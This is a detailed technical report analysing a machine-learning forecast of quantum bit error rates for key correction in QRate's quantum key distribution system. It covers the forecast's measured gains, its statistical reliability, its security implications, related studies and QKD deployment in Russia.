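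They therefore switched to plain gradient boosting and retrained it periodically while the system ran. Retraining lets a model adjust to a lasting change, such as a detector that has become noisier. But it can't prepare the model for a new kind of disturbance, and if the link stays stable, the new data contain no more drifts and jumps than the old.

The conditions seem to have changed along with the model, so the results don't show that retraining is ineffective. The EMA's f_EC was 1.368 in the first test and 1.230 in the second, which left much less room for improvement. The link may have been more stable the second time, or its QBER may have been higher. If the EMA overestimates the QBER by 0.3 percentage points and Alice aims for an f_EC of 1.15, the actual f_EC is 1.42 at a true QBER of 1% but only 1.24 at 3%.

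### The first gain in key bits

How much key the first gain saves depends on the QBER, which the team does not give for either test. A reduction of 0.019 in f_EC saves 0.019 × h(Q) bits for every sifted bit, where h(Q) is again the minimum disclosure:

| Assumed QBER | Saved per sifted bit | Saved per frame of 27,200 bits | Saved per block of 1.36 million bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0015 | 42 | 2,090 |
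| 2% | 0.0027 | 73 | 3,650 |
| 3% | 0.0037 | 100 | 5,020 |
| 5% | 0.0054 | 148 | 7,400 |

A QBER of 2% is a reasonable assumption for QRate's equipment, which averaged between 1.2% and 2.4% in the tests by Borisov and colleagues. At 2%, Alice would disclose about 5,190 bits per frame with the machine learning model and 5,263 with the EMA.

These savings add directly to the length of the final key. In Borisov and colleagues' results, the final key was about 270,000 to 680,000 bits long, roughly 20% to 50% of the block length, depending on the link and the correction scheme. An extra 3,650 bits would lengthen it by 0.5% to 1.3%. In the earlier key-length example, the final key would grow from about 394,000 to 398,000 bits, or 0.9%. The 2022 scheme as a whole had gained far more, 20% to 40% over blind schemes.

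The calculation assumes that Bob loses the same share of frames with both forecasts. The team does not report the frame error rate, and a forecast that lowered f_EC by leaving too small a margin could lose more key in failed frames than it saved. In the example, losing one additional frame in about 110 would cancel the gain. Such a large increase seems unlikely, since fewer than one frame in a thousand failed in the 2022 tests. Mueller and colleagues also found that wrong estimates had no significant effect on the frame error rate, but the LDPC protocol they tested rarely loses a frame because it keeps disclosing bits until decoding succeeds.

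### Why a better forecast helped so little

Forecasting error accounts for only part of f_EC, so a 20% reduction in that error (RMSE) on recorded data is consistent with a reduction in disclosure of only 1.4%.

An f_EC of 1.368 includes the theoretical minimum of 1, which no forecast can reduce. Another 0.15 is a deliberate margin, if the tests used the 2022 scheme's starting value of 1.15. In that case, f_EC would stay at about 1.15 or above even with perfect forecasts. The remaining 0.218 includes the effects of wrong forecasts and of extra rounds for frames that were hard to decode despite a correct forecast. The new model removed 0.019, or about 9%, of this remainder.

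The forecasting errors on recorded data give a rough estimate of the expected gain. Exponential smoothing was off by 0.336 percentage points on average. If overestimates and underestimates were equally common and equally large, overestimates contributed half of this, or 0.168 points per frame. At a QBER of 2%, this adds about 0.08 to f_EC. For the new model, with an average error of 0.245 points, the same calculation gives about 0.06. The expected gain is therefore about 0.02, close to the 0.019 the team measured.

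The match may be partly luck. The calculation ignores the penalty for underestimates, and nobody has published the QBER or the forecasting errors from the live tests. But the calculation shows that, given the offline results, the team should have expected a gain of about one or two percent. It also suggests that even a perfect forecast would have removed only about 0.08 of the excess.

Better predictions help even less on a stable link, because nearly all of the EMA's error there is random variation. At a steady QBER of 2%, knowing the underlying error rate exactly would reduce the typical prediction error by less than 0.01 percentage points and improve f_EC by about 0.002. The gain in the second test was 0.001, as expected if the link was stable at the time.

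Changes to other parts of error correction can affect f_EC more than the forecast does. In simulations by Borisov and colleagues, having both sides decode instead of only Bob improved f_EC by up to 5% at QBERs below 2%, with the same forecasting method. The Italian system that Mueller and colleagues tested averaged an f_EC of 1.166 with LDPC codes, using only the previous frame's QBER as its forecast. They describe the efficiency lost by forecasting this way as very minor. Their frames were more than twice as long as QRate's, their decoder was more exact, and Bob could ask for the bits he was least sure of. The error rates also differed, so the comparison with 1.349 is loose, but it suggests that forecasting is a secondary influence on f_EC.

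A more accurate forecast might also help indirectly, by allowing a starting value lower than 1.15, which Borisov and colleagues chose by experiment using EMA forecasts. If Alice could start at 1.13 without causing more failures, she would save another 0.02, as much as the whole gain in the first test. Nigmatullin and colleagues do not mention adjusting the starting value.

### How reliable are the two results?

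The p-values give some indication of how precise the tests were. If the team used an ordinary two-sided test, a p-value of one in a million means that the difference was nearly five times its standard error, so the standard error was about 0.004. In the second test, it was about 0.001, or perhaps 0.002, because the published f_EC values are rounded. The second test was therefore probably more precise. A gain as large as 0.019 would have been obvious, so the lack of a significant result was not simply due to too little data.

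These figures assume that the frames were independent, which may not be true. After the error rate jumps, the EMA lags for several frames, so f_EC is likely to be too high in all of them. Ten such frames therefore provide less evidence than ten frames from separate occasions.

A standard approximation shows how much this could matter. If ρ is the correlation between one frame's f_EC and the next, and the correlation fades steadily over longer gaps, then n frames are worth about

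n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, three frames count as one, and the first test's p-value rises from one in a million to about 0.005. With ρ = 0.8, nine frames count as one and the p-value is about 0.1, which most scientists would not call significant. The true correlation of f_EC could be much lower than that of the QBER, because f_EC is measured relative to each frame's own error rate. The team names neither the statistical test nor any correction for autocorrelation.

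A more serious uncertainty is whether both methods were tested under the same conditions, because Nigmatullin and colleagues do not describe how they arranged the comparison. The fairest test would correct stored copies of the same frames twice, once with each forecast. Alternating between the methods every few frames would be nearly as good. If the EMA ran one day and the new model the next, a change in the link could explain the whole difference, and a p-value could not rule that out. The EMA's f_EC differed by 0.138 between the two tests, about seven times the gain from machine learning in the first one, so changes in conditions can have effects of this size.

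They do not give the number of frames or the length of the tests either, and a tiny p-value does not imply a long test. If f_EC varied from frame to frame with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 5,300 independent frames per method would be enough for the first result. At 100,000 sifted bits a second, Bob would collect that many in about 24 minutes, which is too short to include the slow drifts that occur over a day. The standard deviation and the bit rate are both invented for illustration.

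Mueller and colleagues reported their 27-hour test in much more detail than is available for the Russian tests, for which neither the length of the link nor the key rate is public. Their link had a loss of 10 dB, and the system produced about 6,700 sifted bits a second, or roughly 10,000 frames over the whole test. They also plotted the QBER, its estimate and the efficiency over time.

It is also unclear how strong the baseline was. Nigmatullin and colleagues mention exponential smoothing when they describe the existing method, but not the 2022 scheme's decoy check. If the baseline lacked that check, part of the new model's 1.4% gain may have come from bursts that the full 2022 scheme would also have caught, and its gain over that scheme would then be smaller.

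### Speed

Nigmatullin and colleagues conclude that their forecasts made key correction faster in the experiments on transmitters, but they report results only for f_EC, which measures disclosure. Speed and disclosure are related, since extra rounds take time and also raise f_EC, but improving one does not guarantee improving the other. Mueller and colleagues point out that there is often a trade-off between efficiency and throughput.

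The new model's effect on speed depends on which mistakes it avoids. Avoiding an overestimate of the error rate lowers f_EC but makes decoding harder and possibly slower. Avoiding a small underestimate may save several exchanges of messages but relatively few bits of key. The new model could therefore have saved no time, or more time than one would expect from the change in f_EC.

The team could settle this by publishing the number of decoder iterations, the number of extra rounds or the throughput. Borisov and colleagues reported iterations and throughput for the 2022 scheme on QRate devices, so these should not be difficult to measure.

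### The claim of "significant improvements"

In their journal abstract, Nigmatullin and colleagues report "significant improvements in error correction efficiency", particularly when the system's calibration drifts or the signal's behavior changes over time. The first test supports this claim if "significant" means statistically significant, but not if it means large. The second test doesn't support it in either sense.

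The claim about difficult conditions is plausible, because averages can hide such an effect. If a tenth of the frames in the first test came from periods of drift, and the model helped only during those periods, then f_EC fell by about 0.19 in those frames, which would be a substantial gain. But the slides do not separate stable periods from unstable ones, and their only result for unfamiliar conditions is that the model became less precise. Both statements could be true if the training data contained enough examples of drift. Results for each type of condition would show which effect matters more in practice.

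Both live tests compared boosted trees with the EMA, so they provide no evidence for or against the abstract's preference for lightweight models over neural networks. The neural networks in the slides were tested only on recorded data.

In the press release from NUST MISIS, Denis Derkach contrasted the method with others tested only in simulations. The closest earlier studies also used real equipment. In 2018, Kiktenko and colleagues measured how accurate their estimates were, but not how much less information would be disclosed with the better ones. Nigmatullin's team measured this saving too, and their results show that a forecast 20% more accurate need not reduce disclosure by a similar share.

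The full article in Physics of Particles and Nuclei may include later tests or the details missing from the slides.

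## Can a wrong prediction make the key less secret?

A wrong QBER forecast should waste some of Alice and Bob's key or time, but it should not make the key less secret. The forecast only guides error correction. Privacy amplification, the step that removes whatever Eve may know, relies on error rates that Bob measures afterwards. This holds only if the two sides account correctly for everything they disclosed, which is harder than it sounds.

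### Two error rates with different uses

| | Forecast QBER | Measured QBER |
|---|---|---|
| Available | before correction | after correction and verification |
| Source | earlier frames and telemetry | the errors Bob found in the verified frames |
| Use | choosing the code and filler, setting the decoder's starting confidence | limiting what Eve may have learned, and so the length of the final key |
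| Effect of a value that is too low | extra rounds or a discarded frame | a final key that is too long |

In the key-length formula of Makarov and colleagues, the forecast affects only the "leak" term, which covers the syndromes, the extra rounds and the hash tags. The tags add 50 bits if the whole block passes verification at once, and up to 2,550 if Alice and Bob have to compare the frames one by one. The forecast influences these counts, but the system subtracts their actual values. Discarded frames are not counted, because none of their bits reach the final key.

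The other terms come from the decoy statistics and the measured QBER. Bob attributes every error in the verified frames to single photons, except for the minimum number that background clicks in empty pulses must have caused. The calculation uses seven statistical limits, with margins wide enough that the chance of any failing is at most one in a trillion.

The two rates must stay separate. Suppose a block contains at least 816,000 single-photon bits with an error rate of at most 5%, but the forecast was 2%. Using the 5% limit, the formula removes about 234,000 bits for what Eve may have learned from the photons. A system that wrongly used the forecast would remove only about 115,000, and its final key would be about 118,000 bits too long.

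### What happens to a bad forecast

The worst overestimates make the 2022 scheme of Borisov and colleagues disclose 16,000 bits per frame, or 800,000 per 50-frame block. In the earlier key-length example, the first term of the formula was only about 657,000 bits, so the calculated length would be negative and the system would discard the block. A severe underestimate can make Alice and Bob lose the frame.

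The decoder can also produce a wrong key, which the hash tags are meant to catch. If Alice's and Bob's blocks differ, the chance that their tags still match is at most about 2.5 in 100 billion. Tupkary, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Security proofs for practical QKD* that this protection works whatever happened during correction. Engineers can therefore tune the correction for normal conditions without proving how often it succeeds. For the same reason, they can use a forecasting model with no guarantee of accuracy.

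Tupkary and colleagues also correct a common misreading of the tags. Different keys rarely produce matching tags, but this does not mean keys with matching tags are probably the same. If a disturbance made Bob's key completely unrelated to Alice's, almost all matching tags would come from different keys. The security definition only requires that Alice and Bob rarely accept keys that differ, and the tags ensure this.

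### Is it enough to count the disclosed bits?

Tupkary and colleagues write that many papers subtract the number of bits Alice disclosed without a proper argument for doing so. Eve can learn something from the number itself, because she can simulate the correction procedure for every possible pair of keys and rule out the pairs that would have needed a different number of bits.

One solution is to set the key length and a maximum disclosure in advance. If Alice sends at most λ bits and Bob sends nothing back, subtracting λ + 1 bits from the key length covers every message she could have sent. A better forecast would then lengthen the key only if it let Alice and Bob choose a lower maximum. Proofs also exist for variable-length keys, but most require the length to depend only on public announcements made before error correction.

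QRate's formula subtracts the information actually disclosed, including in the extra rounds, so the final key length depends on what happens during error correction. Tupkary and colleagues do not discuss QRate's scheme, but their criticism shows that this way of counting needs its own proof. It does not show that QRate's keys are insecure.

The missing information is probably small. If a frame can take up to 31 extra rounds, the number it took fits into five bits. That makes 250 bits for a block, compared with several hundred thousand bits in the final key. But this rough estimate does not replace a proof. Tupkary and colleagues describe a mathematical difficulty, which is that Eve's uncertainty is hard to bound once one assumes that a particular number of bits was needed.

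Forecasting makes the code for one frame depend on how many errors Bob found in earlier frames, often from the same block, so the choice of code can also reveal something about those errors. The exponential moving average has the same problem, so replacing it with machine learning does not create it.

### Models that predict the secret key rate

Some researchers use machine learning to predict the secret key rate itself, which is how much secret key Alice and Bob can safely extract. If Alice and Bob use an overestimate to set the length of the final key, they remove too little of what Eve may know, which is a security fault.

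Researchers build such models for speed. In *Neural network-based prediction of the secret-key rate of quantum key distribution*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied a protocol that encodes information in the amplitude and phase of light waves. No simple formula gives its key rate, so a computer has to find the worst eavesdropping strategy that fits the measurements, which can take minutes or hours. At one noise level, the calculation took 190 seconds on average.

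Zhou and colleagues used this slow method to calculate key rates for 552,000 simulated cases, which took more than 40,000 processor-core hours. They trained a neural network on 95% of the cases and kept the rest for testing. The network takes 29 numbers describing the state of the link and can predict tens of thousands of key rates per second.

Ordinary training treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Zhou and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the predictions below the calculated rates, typically by 5% to 20% in a trial with low noise. The result was sensitive to the settings, and with two others some predictions in the same trial were too high.

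In the main test, 27,379 of the 27,600 predictions were below the calculated rate. The other 221, or 0.8%, were not, so Zhou and colleagues put the probability of a secure prediction at 99.2%.

A 0.8% chance of an insecure result is very high for cryptography. Makarov and colleagues put the total failure probability for the first round of key from QRate's system at less than 3 in 100 billion, though the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. A slight overestimate would not give Eve the whole key, but if the safe length were 400,000 bits and the prediction were 5% too high, the final key would contain 20,000 more bits than the security proof allows. Alice and Bob could not tell which predictions were too high without running the slow calculation again.

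Al-Kuwari, Alqrinawi and colleagues warn in *Machine Learning Techniques for Enhancing Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) that predicting such quantities "does not inherently guarantee security". They report that a later network reached 99.15% and 99.59% on two related protocols. If these are also the percentages of predictions that were secure, the risk is still far too high for setting the length of a key.

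Their warning covers predictions of both the QBER and the key rate, but the danger depends on how a system uses the prediction. Al-Kuwari and colleagues describe one network that predicts both the QBER and the final key length with more than 99% accuracy. Alice and Bob could use the predicted QBER to choose a code even if it were sometimes wrong. They could use the predicted key length to plan how much key a link will supply, but they would need a proof before using it to decide how much of the key to remove.

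### Can someone mislead the model through the link?

Anyone who can disturb the quantum link can also influence the telemetry, and therefore the forecast. The obvious risk is that the link produces less key. If the model misjudges a disturbance, Alice discloses too much or Bob's error correction fails on more frames. This gives an attacker little new power, because anyone with access to the fiber can already stop key production by blocking the light.

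This argument assumes that the equipment records the disturbance correctly. False records would be more serious, because QRate's system uses the same detection probabilities to calculate how many key bits came from single photons. But that danger would exist whatever forecasting method the system used, and even if it used none.

Surveys of the field list risks specific to machine learning. Al-Mohammed and Al-Ali name conditions that differ from the training data, inputs designed to mislead a model, and corrupted training data. They add that learned components are harder to audit and certify than physical countermeasures. Al-Kuwari and colleagues write that researchers rarely address attacks on the models themselves.

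The first of these risks has already affected the model of Nigmatullin and colleagues, without any attacker. Corrupted training data would matter most for the version they retrained while the system ran, since a disturbance could affect its forecasts even after the disturbance had ended. The harm should still be limited to lost key or time, because retraining changes only the forecast.

Al-Mohammed and Al-Ali similarly say that, in QKD generally, the security of finite-length keys still rests mainly on proven bounds, with machine learning as "a real-time companion rather than a replacement".

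None of the public documents on the Russian model describes a test under attack, so it is unknown how much key the system could lose to a deliberate disturbance, or whether the model would perform better or worse than the moving average.

### Noticing a change and detecting an eavesdropper

When decoy telemetry changes suddenly, the model only adjusts its forecast. It does not raise an alarm or determine whether an eavesdropper caused the change, and NUST MISIS does not claim that it does.

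The cause of the errors hardly matters when choosing a code. If a warm detector or an eavesdropper raises the QBER to 4%, the right forecast is 4% either way. If an eavesdropper had been active throughout the training period, the model would have learned to expect the errors they caused. The calculation of the final key length does not depend on the cause either.

Attack detection becomes useful when devices may no longer behave as the security proof assumes. Chongder (2026) notes in *Q-TRACE* that a competent eavesdropper who exploits such a deviation keeps the QBER low. Even a perfect forecast of the QBER would then not reveal the attack.

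Chongder's monitor tests whether a link's statistics could come from any honest link of the same construction. It uses 96 counts in each time window, covering every combination of pulse type, bit, bases and detector result, whereas the forecasting model uses six numbers per record. The monitor needs no examples of attacks. It also ignores changes that affect only the loss, because the decoy calculation remains valid at any loss. A forecasting model has to account for them, since the QBER rises when less light arrives.

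Mistakes also have different consequences here. Chongder writes that a false alarm discards key, while a missed alarm compromises it. In simulations with a false-alarm rate of one per thousand windows, the monitor detected 63.6% of links under known attacks and 28.0% of links under kinds of attack not used in its development. The best competing methods reached 51.2% and 6.7%. Chongder also proves that at least one kind of attack leaves no trace in the telemetry, so no monitor of this type could detect it. Chongder presents the method as a complement to security proofs and device countermeasures.

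Chongder emulated QKD links on an IBM quantum processor, using superconducting circuits in place of light and fiber. In the first analysis, every monitor raised alarms on honest links because the reference data came from different operating conditions. With a reference recorded under matching conditions, Chongder's monitor detected a weak simulated eavesdropper in all 14 attacked cases and raised no false alarms in 66 honest ones.

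## How does this work compare with other machine learning for quantum key distribution?

Most machine learning for QKD either predicts something other than the error rate or is used to prevent errors, which can save far more key than forecasting them. The study closest to the Russian one also predicts the error rate, but it used simulated data.

### An autoencoder for the Cascade protocol

In *Towards Scalable Quantum Key Distribution* (2024), Al-Mohammed, Al-Kuwari and colleagues predict both the QBER and the final key length with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. The predicted QBER helps Alice and Bob set up Cascade, the older correction protocol that finds wrong bits by comparing the parities of blocks and halving the blocks whose parities differ.

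Cascade at first misses the errors in a block that has two, because Alice's and Bob's parities for that block match. They therefore shuffle the bits into new blocks and repeat the process. When they find a wrong bit in a later pass, they go back to the earlier block that contained it. That block had seemed correct, so it must contain another error. One correction can therefore lead to several more.

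Al-Mohammed and colleagues simulated one million attempts to make a key, at rates from 1,000 to 156 million photons a second. They trained the model on 80% of the attempts and tested it on the rest. Later in the paper, they call some of their results "based on real data", which contradicts their description of the dataset. Al-Mohammed also classifies the study as a simulation in a 2026 survey with Al-Ali, *Machine Learning for Specialized QKD Aspects*.

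Al-Mohammed and colleagues report an accuracy above 99%, which they define as the share of predictions that are correct. But the QBER can take any value in a range, so a prediction can only be correct within some tolerance, and they don't say what tolerance they used.

Nigmatullin and colleagues report the size of their errors instead. Their best model had a root-mean-square error of 0.43 percentage points on recorded data, so more than 99% of its forecasts must have been within 5 points of the true QBER. With that tolerance, it too would be "more than 99% accurate". A model that always predicted the average QBER would come close, scoring at least 97.9%. A forecast of 6% for a true QBER of 2% would count as correct but would be useless for choosing a code.

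Al-Mohammed and colleagues also report a mean squared error of 17%, but don't say what quantity or scale it refers to. If the values ran from 0 to 1, the typical error would be about 41% of the full range, which is hard to reconcile with 99% accuracy.

Their claims about speed are just as hard to use. They say that at the highest data rate, the autoencoder takes 4.5 seconds and a traditional calculation would take more than four days. But the traditional calculation ran out of memory, so they simulated its running time instead of measuring it, and they assumed that the work grows with the cube of the input size. In ordinary BB84, Bob doesn't need this calculation, because he can count his errors and then work out the key length with a short formula like QRate's.

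Another problem is that using the model could expose the key. Alice compresses her sifted key with the autoencoder and sends the result to Bob, who reconstructs the key from it. If she sent it over the public line, Eve could run the same decoder on it. Al-Mohammed and colleagues do not calculate how much this message would reveal.

A good QBER forecast would probably help Cascade less than it would help an LDPC code, because Cascade tolerates poor estimates. Al-Mohammed and colleagues do not report the correction efficiency or the number of messages, so the benefit of their predictions is unknown. They suggest decoy states and LDPC codes for future research, and the Russian model was built for a system that uses both.

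### Monitoring data from a Polish network

Haiden's bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Development and Justification of a Physical Layer Model Based on Monitoring Data* (2024), used records from five links in a working network between Poznań and Sochaczew in Poland. The links each span 42 to 57 km in a straight line. The records cover more than a week and include the key rate, QBER, laser power and visibility, a measure of how cleanly light pulses interfere.

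Haiden's neural network estimates the secret key rate and uses the QBER as an input. It relies mainly on measurements from the same moment, so it does not make forecasts, which Haiden leaves to future research. Haiden first tried fitting a physical formula to the data but found it too inaccurate.

Past key rates improved the predictions, as past values do in the Russian model. Adding the rates from 10, 20 and 30 minutes earlier reduced the average error on one link from 54.9 to 43.7 bits per second, which is about 3% of the equipment's rated 1,400. Adding the laser power made almost no difference.

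The links used the same type of equipment, but the correlation between the key rate and its value ten minutes earlier was 0.90 on link 1 and only 0.25 on link 2. A moving average would therefore predict the key rate fairly well on link 1 and poorly on link 2. If the QBER varies between links in the same way, the advantage of a machine learning forecast over a moving average will depend on the link.

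Haiden then tested whether a model could work on links it had not seen in training:

| Training links | Test link | Average error (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 53 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 332 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 3 | 68 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 5 | 47 |

The large error for link 4 means the predictions were about 12% too low. Haiden had used distance as a rough substitute for loss, and link 4 performed better than its distance suggested. Changing the link's loss value from 43 to 20 still left an error of 244 bits per second, because the model had no training data from such a good link. Nigmatullin and colleagues don't report a test on a new link.

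One use Haiden proposes for forecasts is to warn a network before it runs out of key. *Dynamic-Key-Aware Co-Simulation Framework for Next Generation of SCADA Systems* (2025) describes a model that does this for power grid control. The model forecasts the stock of key, with a 95% confidence interval, so that operators can switch to another link or postpone less important tasks. A QBER forecast helps Alice and Bob use each frame efficiently, but it does not predict how much key they will have later.

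### Controlling polarization

Lowering the QBER saves much more key than forecasting it accurately. In the first live test, the Russian team measured a correction efficiency (f_EC) of 1.368 with its older method. At that efficiency, lowering the QBER from 3% to 2% would reduce disclosure by 0.072 bits per sifted bit. That is 27 times the saving from the better forecast in that test, assuming the QBER was 2%. Privacy amplification would also remove less of the key.

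QRate, NUST MISIS and HSE University have worked on this too. Kupriyanov and colleagues trained neural networks to operate the polarization controller in QRate's receiver. They compared two ways of training:

- In supervised learning, the network learns from examples with known answers. The team calculated the answers with the existing analytical solution based on small trial rotations.
- In reinforcement learning, the network learns by trial and error. It first practiced on a simulated controller and then on a real QKD system.

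The second network brought the QBER to 10% in 10 steps, only just below the 11% limit. At that QBER, the ideal formula for BB84 leaves 6% of the sifted bits as key, and with a realistic f_EC of 1.15 it leaves none. The link would therefore need finer adjustment from this starting point before it could be used.

Kupriyanov and colleagues report that reinforcement learning was no more accurate than supervised learning. But engineers do not have to calibrate the controller first, because the network learns how the controller behaves. The network could also learn to handle detector imperfections that the analytical solution ignores.

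In their slides, the researchers call this the first use of machine learning to tune the polarization controller of a QKD system in real time. That claim is doubtful, or at least depends on the definition. Al-Kuwari and colleagues list a 2022 study in which a neural network predicted polarization changes caused by mechanical stress on the fiber, also in real time. This lowered the QBER of a BB84 system from 6.1% to just over 1.5%. Al-Mohammed and Al-Ali give a 3.88-fold reduction for what is probably the same study and classify its data as field data.

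Predicting drift does not always require a neural network. *Rate-Fidelity Control for Wide-Area Quantum Links* (2026) uses 68 hours of polarization measurements, 24 of them for training. The polarization tends to drift at a similar rate from one short period to the next, so the model looks up what happened after similar drifts in a million randomly chosen past moments.

This gives a distribution of possible drifts, whereas the Russian model gives only an expected QBER. A distribution would also be useful for error correction, because Alice could choose a code that covered, say, 95% of the likely error rates. That would help to avoid harmful underestimates.

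### Predicting phase drift

Some QKD systems encode bits in the phase of light (the position of a wave within its cycle) instead of its polarization. Temperature changes and vibration make the phase drift, so these systems must often stop to recalibrate.

In 2019, Jing-Yang Liu and colleagues used an LSTM network to predict the drift and correct it during operation. According to Al-Kuwari and colleagues, this increased the share of time available for sending key from 50% to 83% without raising the QBER. If nothing else changed, the system would produce 66% more key.

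That is far more than the Russian forecast could gain, but the phase system had been spending half its time on calibration. A system that already sent key 90% of the time could gain at most 11%. The LSTM also needs regular retraining on new data, as the Russian team's model did in its second live test.

Other researchers have applied the idea to longer links. *Research progress of artificial intelligence empowered quantum communication and quantum sensing systems* (2025) describes an LSTM on a programmable chip that predicted phase drift over 500 km. The system used twin-field QKD, in which Alice and Bob both send light to a station between them, where the two signals interfere. This requires an especially stable phase.

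Conventional methods also work at such distances, so machine learning is not essential there. *Independent Optical Frequency Combs Powered 546 km Field Test* (2024) describes a twin-field link stabilized in two stages. A fast correction removed most of the drift, and then an ordinary feedback controller removed the rest by stretching the fiber slightly. These two experiments used different links, so they don't show whether prediction or feedback is better.

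Researchers also use machine learning to choose a system's settings. *OptiQKD* (Mohamed, Kaldari and Al-Kuwari, 2026) proposes a framework that adjusts them in real time to raise the key rate and lower the QBER. For BB84 under water, Al-Kuwari and colleagues describe a neural network that chooses the detector's field of view and how long it stays open. The network reduced the QBER by a factor of up to 100 over distances of 10 to 40 meters. Stray light is a large problem under water, so better settings can help much more there than on a stable fiber link.

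### Comparing the results

Al-Mohammed and Al-Ali warn that results are comparable only if they use the same measure. The studies closest to the Russian work differ in their measures and also in what they compare their models with:

| Work | Predicts or controls | Data | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigmatullin and colleagues | next QBER | recordings and live tests | moving average already in use | 1.4% less disclosure in one test, no significant change in another |
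| Al-Mohammed and colleagues | QBER and key length | simulation | slow calculation with simulated running times | over 99% accuracy, tolerance not given |
| Haiden | current key rate | five working links | fitted physical formula | average error of 44 to 68 bits per second with the final model |
| Kupriyanov and colleagues | polarization | simulation and a real system | analytical solution | 10% QBER in 10 steps |
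| 2019 phase study, from Al-Kuwari and colleagues | phase drift | phase-encoded BB84 system | repeated stops for calibration | time for sending key up from 50% to 83% |

The Russian team's gain looks small in this table, partly because the team chose a demanding test. It compared its model with a method that already worked fairly well. It measured the effect on error correction as well as forecast accuracy, and accuracy, even at 99%, does not measure how much key a model saves.

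### What the surveys ask for

Al-Kuwari and colleagues write that much of the training data in this field comes from simulations, so a model may fail with real noise and differences between devices. Of the ten representative studies that Al-Mohammed and Al-Ali rated, seven used simulated data and only three were fully validated in the field. Their survey concentrates on satellites, mobile links and other special uses, so studies of ordinary fiber links may be better validated.

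The Russian work is stronger than most on this point because the team used real data for both development and testing. Of the models Al-Kuwari and colleagues discuss for predicting a link's performance, only the autoencoder trained on simulated data predicts the QBER.

The survey also recommends lightweight models that can run in real time on limited hardware. The Russian team's boosted decision trees are a sensible choice for this, although the team has not published their running times. Another of the survey's suggestions is online learning, in which a model keeps adapting as conditions change. The Russian team tried something close to this in its second live test.

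The work does much less to meet the third request, for shared datasets and benchmarks. Al-Mohammed and Al-Ali recommend open datasets with descriptions of the link and the hardware. Nigmatullin and colleagues have not described their data in that detail, so other researchers cannot use the same data to check the ranking of the eight models or test other models.

Al-Mohammed and Al-Ali also recommend using all the data from one link or session either for training or for testing, so that no test record has close neighbors in the training data. This advice applied to five of the ten studies they rated, and none of the five followed it fully. Nigmatullin and colleagues do not say how they divided their data.

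How much this matters depends on how QRate would use the model. If QRate trained a separate model on data from each customer's link, poor performance on unfamiliar links would be a problem only at the start, when the system could use the moving average instead. If it installed the same trained model everywhere, the company would first need to run a test like Haiden's, with whole links left out of the training data.

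## Where is quantum key distribution used, and how much does a small gain matter there?

Few organizations outside universities use QKD. DSIT's *Quantum key distribution research report* (2026), an independent study for the British government based on 38 interviews, found a small number of users in banking and aerospace, all doing research or running testbeds and pilots. New networks are still opening. One connects Prague, Brno and Ostrava, and the Czech Technical University (CTU, 2026) describes it as a complete national backbone. The British study lists no interviewees from Russia, where a telecom operator began selling a QKD-based service in November 2026.

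### QRate's equipment and links

Makarov and colleagues examined an industrial prototype of QRate's system, built in 2021, and rated four of its potential security problems as high risk. Three concerned the detectors, which an eavesdropper might control with light or exploit through their unequal efficiency or recovery time after a click. The fourth was that Alice and Bob calibrate the system over a line the eavesdropper can reach. QRate addressed all four before the paper came out. The next step, official certification, is classified in Russia.

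QRate's best-documented public link connects two Moscow universities, MTUCI (the Moscow Technical University of Communications and Informatics) and NUST MISIS. The link uses QRate equipment and produces up to 30 kilobits of key a second, enough for more than ten high-speed encryptors, according to RUSSOFT's *A Pilot Quantum Network with Open Access Launched in Moscow* (2021). NUST MISIS's *The first open access quantum network launched in Russia* describes five nodes in the two universities' buildings. Companies, agencies and student startups can use the nodes free of charge to develop software that works with quantum keys. In one demonstration, an operator controlled a robotic arm over the protected link.

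Other trials were smaller. At Moscow's Sheremetyevo Airport, QRate and the company Security Code tested a 5.5 km line between a terminal and a data center, Inside Quantum Technology reported. QRate, MTUCI and the company Mostcom also sent quantum keys 3.1 km through the air. ICT.Moscow suggests this method for places where laying fiber is impossible or unprofitable.

None of the public documents on the machine learning model shows it in a commercial product. Makarov and colleagues do not list a machine learning forecast among the prototype's processing steps, and Pavlov, QRate's technical director, does not mention one in his 2025 slides on applications. QRate could have added the model since then without announcing it. Changing the software of certified equipment may require official approval, which outsiders would not see.

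### Russia's trunk network

Russian Railways builds and runs the country's main quantum network. In September 2026 its chief executive, Oleg Belozerov, said the network was more than 7,800 km long, according to the state broadcaster's site Vesti.ru (2026). He also said that a link between Vladivostok and Khabarovsk would follow in 2027.

The network's growth has slowed. It doubled to more than 7,000 km in 2024, about what the plan required, according to minutes of the Russian Academy of Sciences (2025). The schedule in Pavlov's slides set targets of 8,691 km by the end of 2025 and 15,399 km by 2030. If Belozerov's figure counts the same lines, the network was still roughly 900 km short of the 2025 target nine months after the deadline.

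Commercial use began only in 2026. In July the network passed an assessment by FSTEC, the Russian agency for technical information protection, so Russian Railways could offer services on it (iXBT.com, 2026). In October the company told the news agency Prime (2026) that it was working with a telecom operator, financial technology firms and energy companies. The operator TransTeleCom then launched "Kvant VPN", a protected connection for companies and government bodies (ServerNews, *«Квантовый» VPN*, 2026).

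The largest publicly described use is a pilot that connects data centers of the Federal Treasury and the bank PSB. According to ComNews (2026), it spans more than 1,200 km and carries up to 10 gigabits of encrypted traffic a second. ComNews does not name the maker of the QKD equipment, and none of these reports shows how much of the trunk network is QRate's. Other Russian designs are also in use. The Academy's minutes describe a separate university network that runs two protocols different from QRate's.

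### Links with key to spare

Perfect secrecy requires one fresh key bit for every bit of data. A link carrying 10 gigabits a second would need key more than 300,000 times as fast as the Moscow university link produces it. Networks therefore use quantum keys in ordinary ciphers, where one short key protects a great deal of traffic.

Suppose ten encryptors each take a new 256-bit key every minute. Together they use about 43 bits a second, and the Moscow link can supply 30,000. In the earlier example, the machine learning model's better live test corresponded to about 0.9% more key. On the Moscow link that would add about 270 bits a second, which users would not notice because the supply is already about 700 times the demand.

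The Treasury pilot probably needs an even lower key rate. Stanislav Prokofyev, rector of the university that hosted the pilot's presentation, told ComNews that key generation there "is measured in minutes". He presented this as an advance because frequent automatic key changes replace rare manual ones. Generating a 256-bit key every five minutes, for example, would require less than one bit per second.

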